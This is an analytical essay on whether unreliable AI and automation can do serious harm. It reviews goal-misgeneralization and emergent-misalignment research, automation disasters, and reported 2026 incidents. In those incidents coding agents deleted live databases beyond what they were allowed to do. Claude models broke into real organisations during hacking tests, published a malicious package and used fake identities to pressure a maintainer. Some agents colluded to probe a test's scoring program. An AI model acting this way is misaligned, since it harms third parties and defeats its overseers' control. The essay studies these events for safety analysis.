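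The number of steps depends largely on what the program has access to. A program that controls a plant's valves can open the wrong one in a single action, whereas if it only drafts instructions, a human operator must first decide to follow them. Random behavior was harmless in the game with the spheres because its designers had ensured that no mistake could have serious consequences. In the real world, mistakes can do serious harm, as Bundy's example of automatic missile defence illustrates.

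Langosco and colleagues are right that a system without skill can't steer toward a distant goal, but their word "only" is misleading if it suggests that accidents do little damage. Incompetence doesn't limit the damage a single wrong action can do, so the distinction gives some support to version B but none to version A.

Pursuing a wrong goal doesn't always take many steps either. Shah and colleagues also trained an agent to chop down trees in a small simulated world, where trees grew back more slowly the fewer were left. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that getting faster always increased its reward. Once it was good enough to cut down nearly every tree, its reward collapsed and stayed low for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In versions where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, it wiped them out permanently. The agent created the novel situation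 itself, using only the chopping skill it had been practising.

### From games to language models

These experiments are several years old, and their agents were tiny by current standards. Researchers have since found similar failures in language models, though mostly in models they deliberately trained to fail.

In the closest equivalent of CoinRun, a language model learned to choose option A, much as the CoinRun agent learned to go to the end of the level. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on 1,266 multiple-choice math problems in which the correct answer was always option A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct answer in random positions. Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, chose A 94% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, not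 far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The models often still worked out the right number and wrote it down, but then chose A anyway. For one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, an AI judge found this mismatch in 66% of the answers, while a stricter check that only compared the numbers found it in 19%. The true rate is uncertain, but both figures were low or close to zero without the biased training. This is good evidence that the models had the skill they needed for the intended task, and so met Shah's second condition.

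Mishra and colleagues also gave the models a choice between a harmful option and honest work. The most susceptible model chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was labelled A and never when it was labelled B. The test used a single question, sampled 50 times in each arrangement, but it shows how a habit of choosing A can lead to a harmful choice without any malice. The larger Qwen models mostly resisted the biased training. Size alone doesn't explain this, since the Llama model that collapsed was larger than one of the Qwen models that resisted. Further training with shuffled answers repaired some models, but others kept choosing A too often, particularly on subjects outside math.

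Always choosing A is a very limited goal that gives a model little to aim for. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found more varied behavior. After they gave GPT-4o extra training on writing insecure computer code, it began to misbehave on questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The model told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

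*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. When the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. So the code alone did not cause the effect, and the model had apparently learned something about the kind of author who would write such code without a good reason.

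Rare misbehavior can evidently come from a consistent tendency. The persona study traced misaligned answers in the model it examined to a small set of patterns in the model's internal activity that existed before the extra training. Suppressing these patterns during training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the extra training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. The error measure in the "Hot Mess" paper would class most misbehavior that occurs in 6% of answers as noise, but these results weaken the case for treating scattered failures as accidents.

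Some of the bad answers might still come from a model that the extra training had simply damaged. Domingues and colleagues criticize earlier tests for not separating this from real misalignment. Their benchmark covers eight models and thirteen training sets, and measures ability and coherence as well as eight kinds of misbehavior. For twelve of the training sets, they also trained each model on good answers to the same prompts, and these control models showed almost no emergent misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehavior often misbehaved in different ways, so that rate alone is a poor guide to what a model might do.

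This work mostly measures models' written answers to questions, which is very different from carrying out a harmful plan. It shows that wrong tendencies learned in training can spread to other situations while the model stays capable.

### Would a wrong goal show itself in time?

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) objects that in real settings, a wrong goal often looks like incompetence. Some skin-cancer software learned to associate rulers with malignant tumors, because the training photographs of malignant tumors were more likely to include one. Such a system may spot rulers very well, but it will detect cancer poorly in more varied photographs, and nobody will want to use it. Hadshar concludes that systems with very wrong goals are unlikely to be deployed. All the examples of goal misgeneralization in the review came from demonstrations, and Hadshar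 found no case of real-world harm.

This is a good reason to expect developers to catch crude failures, but only if the test includes the more varied photographs. If the test images all keep the same link between rulers and cancer, the software passes. The objection is weakest where the intended and unintended goals lead to the same behavior in every situation the developer can test.

Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange someone's social life. Until the pandemic starts, the goal of booking restaurants leads to the same behavior as the goal of booking whatever the user prefers, so ordinary tests could not distinguish the two. Shah and colleagues also describe a more worrying hypothetical system, which has a wrong goal and knows that people will shut it down if it behaves badly. It therefore behaves well in training, and its test results look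 just like those of a system with the right goal. Such a system needs to understand its own situation well, which makes it a much less brittle threat than the restaurant booker.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built small language models that fail in this delayed way. They first taught a model to imitate two characters, one that answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and one that does the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. A tester who saw only the B score would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't answer the B questions.

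In a version with years as labels, a model trained on tasks from 2025 still performed poorly on those from 2026 and 2027. Training it on the 2026 tasks then fixed its performance on those, but not on the 2027 tasks. The researchers designed this failure into the model, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures arise naturally. But it shows that fixing each failure as it appears can leave the next one in place. Similarly, Domingues and colleagues point out that some remedies for emergent misalignment produce models that pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt contains certain cues.

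Flawed behavior has also reached the public in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

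OpenAI thinks a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the behavior. That reward was a poor guide to what the company wanted, so this isn't a clean case of goal misgeneralization. It still answers the objection, because pleasing people looked like good performance in the tests meant to catch problems. The quick withdrawal partly supports Hadshar's view, since the flaw became obvious once many people were using the model.

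A more trivial fault lasted much longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several generations of its models kept mentioning goblins. The company had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about such creatures while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, the habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in responses without the Nerdy setting, where the reward didn't apply. No collapse in test scores revealed the problem. The habit was harmless and hardly a goal, but OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5, which also had it, before finding the cause.

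## Serious harm done by incompetent automation

Official investigators have documented several counterexamples to version A of the safety argument, that a brittle system can do no serious harm of any kind. The best-documented cases are older than today's chatbots, and most involved simple control software that could not learn. That makes them better evidence, because if such software can kill hundreds of people, serious harm doesn't require doing well in novel situations.

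### One faulty sensor

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made the aircraft unstable in some critical situations. Boeing's remedy included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains how MCAS contributed to two crashes. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

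A sensor on each side of the fuselage measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too steep, the wing can lose lift. When the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface at the tail, to lower the nose. MCAS used only one of the two sensors on any given flight, so it couldn't detect a bad reading by comparing it with the other sensor's. If the reading stayed high, MCAS activated again.

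In October 2018, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled against it. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabilizer. They landed safely, but the captain's log entry didn't mention the switches. The next day, with a different crew flying, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

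On March 10, 2019, a false reading on an Ethiopian Airlines flight triggered MCAS four times in about six minutes. The plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

MCAS was brittle. It worked as intended when the sensor was right, but Boeing had never properly examined what would happen when the sensor was wrong. After the first crash, the company told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that it had identified possible false readings but left them out of its failure analysis. In June 2016, when an engineer asked about faulty readings, a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result "catastrophic".

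The committee blamed Boeing's managers and weak FAA oversight as well as the software, and some critics have pointed to the airlines' maintenance and the pilots' skill. Version A still fails, because a brittle system in use always has people around it, and their mistakes are part of how it does harm.

The crashes also don't fully fit the "Hot Mess" paper's description of industrial accidents as the result of unpredictable behavior. Given the same false reading, MCAS made the same mistake every time. Its error-incoherence was therefore zero, yet nobody would say it was pursuing its own goal in any sense that matters for version B.

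### One server out of eight

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in installing new software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed what happened in its 2013 settlement with the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

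Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked without it.

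Seven years later, Knight set out to install new code on the router's eight servers. The code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. Power Peg no longer had a counter to stop it, so it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

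Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them. Once trading started, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight's loss was severe for the business and had some effect on other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight made more than half the trades. The router could not handle anything new, and the people who could made things worse under pressure.

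### A pedestrian the car couldn't classify

The crash of Uber's test car is the only one of these four older cases that involved machine learning, which self-driving developers use to recognize objects. On March 18, 2018, the car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, describes in unusual detail what the software did.

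The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough to avoid the crash, but the software kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
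| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it had to predict her path from a single position and usually treated her as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

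When the software finally detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. By the end of that second, braking within the limit Uber had set could no longer prevent the crash. The software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car was going 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

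Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The remaining safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as one contributing factor. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react.

Uber responded to its system's unreliability by weakening the brakes with a delay, although the usual hope is that people will give an unreliable system less to do. It did so because the problems caused by false alarms were obvious in every test, while the harm from a missed emergency had not yet appeared.

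### Automatic accusations of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency used a $47 million system called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud. It was conventional software that compared records and applied rules. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency let it decide many cases without human review. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of Detroit Free Press reporting, describes a fault in importing data that often left the system without the information it needed, but the system still issued fraud accusations.

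One of them was Grant Bauserman, who had drawn benefits for about six months after leaving a job. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency demanded $19,910 from him in December 2014. Bauserman protested online, but six months later the agency seized his tax refund. It eventually admitted that he had been eligible for the benefits and had concealed nothing, and returned the money. The agency sent another claimant, Teddy Broe, his notices through an online account he had stopped using because he no longer received benefits. He too lost tax refunds before the agency reversed its decision. The court ruled that people could sue the state for damages over such treatment.

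The state later reviewed the fraud penalties that claimants hadn't appealed. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the computer had decided 40,195 of these cases on its own, and reviewers reversed 85% of those findings. In another 22,589 cases, an investigator had become involved after the computer started the process, and reviewers reversed 44%.

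Human involvement seems to have helped, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. But nearly half the findings that an investigator handled were still wrong.

The agency also noted that most people in the reversed cases had received money they weren't entitled to, without intending fraud. That makes the record somewhat less bad than it sounds, but being accused of fraud is much worse than being told you made an honest mistake. The state refunded more than $20.8 million. In January 2024, a court approved a further $20 million settlement covering about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

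### AI agents with access to live data

AI agents have caused a different kind of accident, in which a model with far broader skills takes one destructive step. The evidence for these accidents is much weaker than what an official investigation would provide, and some of it comes mainly from the person who suffered the loss.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than a thousand executives and companies, even though he had told it to make no changes, and also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable.

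In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported that the agent had run into a login problem while working in a test environment. The agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held both the database and the backups at Railway, the firm's hosting company. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway later recovered the data. Crane's account is the main source for what the agent did and why.

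Amazon disputes the cause of a third incident. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the company's coding agent Kiro had interrupted one of its cloud services for 13 hours the previous December by deleting and rebuilding part of the system. Amazon blamed an employee who had set the access permissions too broadly. The two explanations are compatible, since an agent can delete only what its permissions let it reach.

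These losses alarmed the businesses, but they were mostly recoverable, and they are weak evidence about serious harm. They do show how readily people give agents access to things that matter. In more serious incidents in the summer of 2026, models broke into real companies' systems during security tests.

The cause of a much graver case is still in dispute. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. The US military was using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that incorporates AI and helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's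 Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know whether Claude had played any role in the strike.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Until it does, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether the AI made an error, passed on an old one, or had little to do with what happened. Version A fails even without this case, so the argument against it doesn't need to rely on it.

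### How small errors became large harm

The original faults were small: a bad sensor, a forgotten server, a wrong label, a faulty data import. The amount of harm depended mostly on what happened next, and a simple formula captures part of it:

expected harm = error rate × number of actions × harm per error

The FAA made an estimate of this kind for the 737 MAX in December 2018, between the two crashes. It assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly if MCAS activated by mistake. It predicted that, without a software fix, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing more than 2,900 people.

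To see how low an error rate this implies, suppose that each aircraft makes 1,500 flights a year, a round number chosen for illustration. The fleet would make 4,800 × 30 × 1,500 = 216 million flights. Fifteen crashes would be one in every 14.4 million flights, with an average of about 193 deaths in each. So:

(1 ÷ 14.4 million) × 216 million × 193 ≈ 2,900 deaths

One failure in 14.4 million attempts would be a very low rate in almost any other industry. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought the FAA's assumption about pilots was far too generous. The early record supports that view, since two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in the model's first two years of service, when the fleet had fewer than 400 aircraft.

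Knight's loss, by contrast, came from a very large number of trades with a small average loss. The $460 million was spread over 4 million trades, or about $115 each, which a large broker would hardly notice. A failure rate on its own is therefore a poor measure of danger. An agent that fails far more often than MCAS could be harmless if it takes few actions and none of them matters much.

**Access** determines how much harm each error can do. Boeing also put a version of MCAS on an Air Force refueling tanker, where it used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and had limited power to lower the nose. Pilots could switch it off just by pulling back on the stick. The airliner's version could originally move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees and let the software activate at lower speeds. These changes gave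 the software much more control over the aircraft without making it any better at detecting a false reading.

**Speed** determines how many errors occur before anyone can stop them. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute while its staff looked for the cause. The SEC observed that the speed of automated trading can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The formula doesn't account for speed, so it gives the same total for a million small errors in one morning as for a million spread over ten years, when people would have time to learn from the first few hundred.

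**Copies** repeat the same flaw in many places. Every 737 MAX carried the same software, whereas human pilots don't all make the same mistake. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the planes between the two crashes. Copies of an AI model also share flaws, although given the inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured, they won't all fail on the same attempt. Errors can also spread from one automated system to another in a chain reaction.

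In the Michigan case, the state could review tens of thousands of decisions and return the money, though it couldn't undo the months people spent without it. Railway could recover a deleted database. But nobody can reverse a fatal crash, so a system that controls a vehicle needs to be far more reliable than one that controls payments.

**Misplaced trust** removes the last safeguard. Boeing relied on pilots to correct the software within seconds but didn't tell them it existed. Uber relied on a single operator to watch a car that usually drove itself, although people predictably stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. A system that fails rarely can therefore be more dangerous to supervise than one that fails every few minutes, because frequent failures keep the supervisor alert.

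All five factors concern how people use a system, and people can improve any of them without changing the system's abilities. Greater competence would have prevented some of these accidents, since a better driving system would have recognized the pedestrian. But the systems did not need competence in novel situations to cause the harm.

### Will people keep unreliable systems away from important work?

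A defender of version A could accept all this and still argue that it hardly matters in practice, because sensible organizations won't give an unreliable system the chance to do serious harm. The best case for this is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the agent reliability study. They argue that AI spreads slowly through safety-critical work because organizations need evidence that it is dependable, and regulators often require such evidence. They also argue that a poorly controlled system makes too many damaging errors to be worth using. Their example is self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records have fallen behind more careful ones. They don't claim that accidents won't happen, and they want regulation to strengthen these pressures.

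Waymo's gradual expansion from suburban Phoenix fits their description well. The four older cases partly fit it too, since people eventually restricted or changed each system. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) confirms that the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX. Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when it can't avoid a collision.

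But the restrictions came after the harm. The argument depends on the organization knowing that its system is unreliable, and Knight didn't know. Bad incentives don't explain the accident, since Knight bore the loss itself. It had even had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate prices on the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that fault without considering whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

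The argument also depends on the organization being harmed by its own errors. In Michigan, the errors first hurt unemployed people, while the agency collected penalties from them, and the automatic decisions continued for 22 months. A company whose product annoys its customers usually hears about it sooner, but people on benefits couldn't switch to another unemployment agency.

Regulators are supposed to step in where incentives fail, but two of these cases show how they can miss a problem. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, so it got less scrutiny than a new one would have. In Arizona, the state committee overseeing self-driving cars met only twice, and officials collected no safety information from the companies. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* adds that Uber's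 40 cars in Tempe had already been in other crashes, and Uber had kept testing.

The claim is reasonable as a general tendency, but it doesn't always hold. It holds best when failures are frequent, visible and harmful to the people who chose the system. Rare failures are much harder to catch. AI agents are a difficult case because they do well often enough to be given access, then sometimes fail at a task they have done before. An employer who watched Lemkin's agent work for a week might well have trusted it with the database.

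One objection to using these cases is that they were bound to make the argument look bad, since each became famous because the safeguards failed. Investigators don't write reports about systems that cautious managers declined to buy, so the cases can show that unreliable systems sometimes get through, but not how often.

### What incident databases can't show

The same problem affects the databases that researchers use to track harm from AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news stories, lists the Michigan case as one incident with 14 reports. Such a collection is useful for finding examples but far less useful for estimating how dangerous AI is.

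The main difficulty with incident counts is that we rarely know how many tasks the systems performed. Suppose a database lists 20 accidents with one system and 5 with another. If the first handled 100 million tasks and the second handled 10,000, the second is 2,500 times as likely to cause an accident per task. Waymo publishes the distance its cars have driven, so its accident rate can be calculated. Most users of AI agents publish nothing comparable. A rise in reported incidents may therefore mean that AI has become more dangerous, that people use it more, or that journalists are more interested in it.

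News coverage also favors sudden, obvious failures. An agent that deletes a company's data in nine seconds makes a good story, and its owner has a reason to tell it. A thousand slightly wrong insurance decisions are less likely to be reported, and the people affected may never learn that software was involved. Near misses are even less likely to be reported. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS nearly caused a disaster on the same aircraft. The crew prevented it but left the crucial detail out of the aircraft's log, so the next crew didn't know about it and no public database could have included it.

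Counting incidents also ignores their size, which can be hard to establish. In Michigan, Government Technology wrote of at least 20,000 falsely accused residents, while Michigan Radio's *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek* (2022) reported that the lawsuit could cover as many as 40,000 people. The settlement covered about 3,000. These figures measure different things, but each gives a very different impression of the harm. The reversal rates are much more informative because the state reviewed whole categories of cases, including ones that nobody had complained about. Very few organizations conduct such reviews voluntarily.

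Among the cases with official findings, the two 737 MAX crashes caused the most deaths, and they came from software with no general intelligence. They killed 346 passengers and crew, and a diver died during the recovery work. None of the harms, including the strike in Minab, was irrecoverable for humanity. This evidence therefore doesn't refute versions B and C, since no program pursued a wrong goal in any useful sense or gained power over people. It is harder to tell from these cases how much more harm an equally brittle system could do, because these systems controlled only an aircraft, a brokerage's orders, a test car and a state's benefit claims, and that access limited the harm their failures could do.

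## The 2026 intrusions by models that misjudged their situation

Most of the software in those accidents was simple and could do little beyond one routine. In 2026, some of the most capable AI models broke into real organizations' computers during security tests, apparently because they misread where they were or what they had permission to do. They hacked competently but judged an unfamiliar situation badly, so these incidents test the safety argument on a very different kind of system.

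### An exercise with an open connection

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test how well it can hack. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the tester invents a company, builds a small network for it and hides secret information, the flag, on that network. The model has to break in and find the flag. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four such exercises in which Claude models got into the systems of real organizations.

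The same outside firm built all four. The instructions stated that each model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also did not list which systems were in scope. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in the public versions, because the purpose was to measure what they could do. The incidents spanned seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work and no human taking part.

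Anthropic went through its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident in July. It found three of the incidents among about 141,000 test runs, and the fourth in a batch that its first search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed any sign of internet access, and far fewer can have also involved a hacking task that the model couldn't finish, so the full count may make the behavior look rarer than it is under those conditions.

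### How each model went wrong

Claude Mythos 5 settled on a plan that involved publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. It needed an account, and it spent most of the session trying to get past the sign-up checks. It tried one approach after another, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. It published the package after about 1,400 actions.

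Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that routinely examine new packages in isolation. One firm's scanner leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

Early in the run, the model wrote that the site's defenses looked like the real internet. In the next step it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but then talked itself into being fairly confident that the internet was simulated. Anthropic's first account of the events, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), adds that the model took the calendar date, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment. Its training data presumably ended before then, in which case the present day was itself a novel situation.

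Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against the right target without success, then found a real company with almost the same name. It recognized that the company's website and users were real, but wrongly assumed they were part of the exercise because it could reach them from the exercise network. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. The same company was also mistaken for the target in three other runs.

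An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the target down after 24 hours. The model went looking for it, reached the internet, and ran many checks on whether what it had found was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet, then attacked unrelated systems nearby and got into one. When it finally recognized the name of a real company, it declared the company out of scope and stopped.

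In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its target unreachable by mistakenly giving it a network address that another machine was already using. The model understood that the task was now impossible and tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and meanwhile broke into a third party's machine that it thought was part of the exercise.

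### An honest mistake?

If Mythos 5 couldn't tell a real system from a simulated one, it failed because it lacked skill in unfamiliar conditions. If it could tell and went ahead anyway, it had that skill, and the fault was in what it was willing to do.

When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognize the signs, but something about the run stopped it from doing so.

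The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. The fresh copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the original model ignored the issue in 27% of its actions. The copies also lacked the earlier context, including the false statement that there was no internet access. A human contractor told the same thing by the client would also discount some odd signs, though perhaps not over 1,800 actions.

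The researchers also ran resampling experiments, in which they changed the evidence at a chosen point in a transcript and let the model continue from there many times. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, they added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its behavior hardly changed. It still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time.

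A single line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet had a much larger effect. After reading that line, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The model's beliefs about its situation therefore did affect its actions, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Reminders worked in a similar way. The model stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a message restating the limits of the task. That fell to 55% when the model had taken one step of its own work since the reminder, and to 40% after three steps. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction.

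When questioned soon after it committed to the plan, the model acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, although the evidence had grown. When it did admit a chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it retreated from the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

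Researchers also looked for hidden doubts in the model's internal activity and found traces of them, but the tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The model's behavior is probably best described as motivated reasoning, which in people also falls between an error and a lie.

Opus 4.7 was mistaken about whether it had permission. Extra evidence that the company was real made no difference, since the model already thought it was. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the model's rate of engagement with the site from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was just reading. A direct note from the operator cut the rate to zero. When asked whether it had authorization, the model answered yes 75% of the time. When asked who had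 granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model acknowledged every time that it did not. A single follow-up question could correct the error, but nobody was present to ask one.

Resampling makes the internal model's decision to stop look less reassuring. When the researchers replayed the run from the point where the model had recognized the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. But when they told it beforehand that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always quit within four steps of finding its target gone. Like the early Opus 4.6, it seems to have attacked strangers partly because it had no good way to give up.

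### Bad setup or bad behavior

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is another name for a scaffold, and alignment is how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. The company had a reasonable case, because it had given the models false information and told them to break into something, and realistic details are normal in such exercises. The newest of the three models had also stopped on its own.

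By August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the intrusions on a failure of operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September, it called the last two biased reasoning and recklessness, and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

The July reading is right about prevention, since a sealed connection would have stopped all four incidents and a clear list of permitted targets might have stopped most of them. But it doesn't explain why the models behaved so badly once the setup had failed, and a test in Britain makes it harder to attribute their behavior entirely to the setup.

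The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran its own hacking exercise that July and deliberately gave the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5's actions affected real people or organizations in nine of its 43 runs.

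The setup was partly to blame here too, since faulty instructions in some runs led the model to think that no permitted solution existed. But AISI saw the same behavior in some runs with adequate instructions. Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the model kept attacking after learning that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the test as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models. These results are the best evidence against an honest mistake, and they come from outside Anthropic.

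METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the four Claude incidents with access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. It doesn't appear to have published its findings yet.

The OpenAI incident, which METR has already investigated, was different in kind. OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed environment through a previously unknown software flaw. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that some 1,200 agents that should have worked separately sent each other over 70,000 messages through an unapproved board, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their apparent motive was to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

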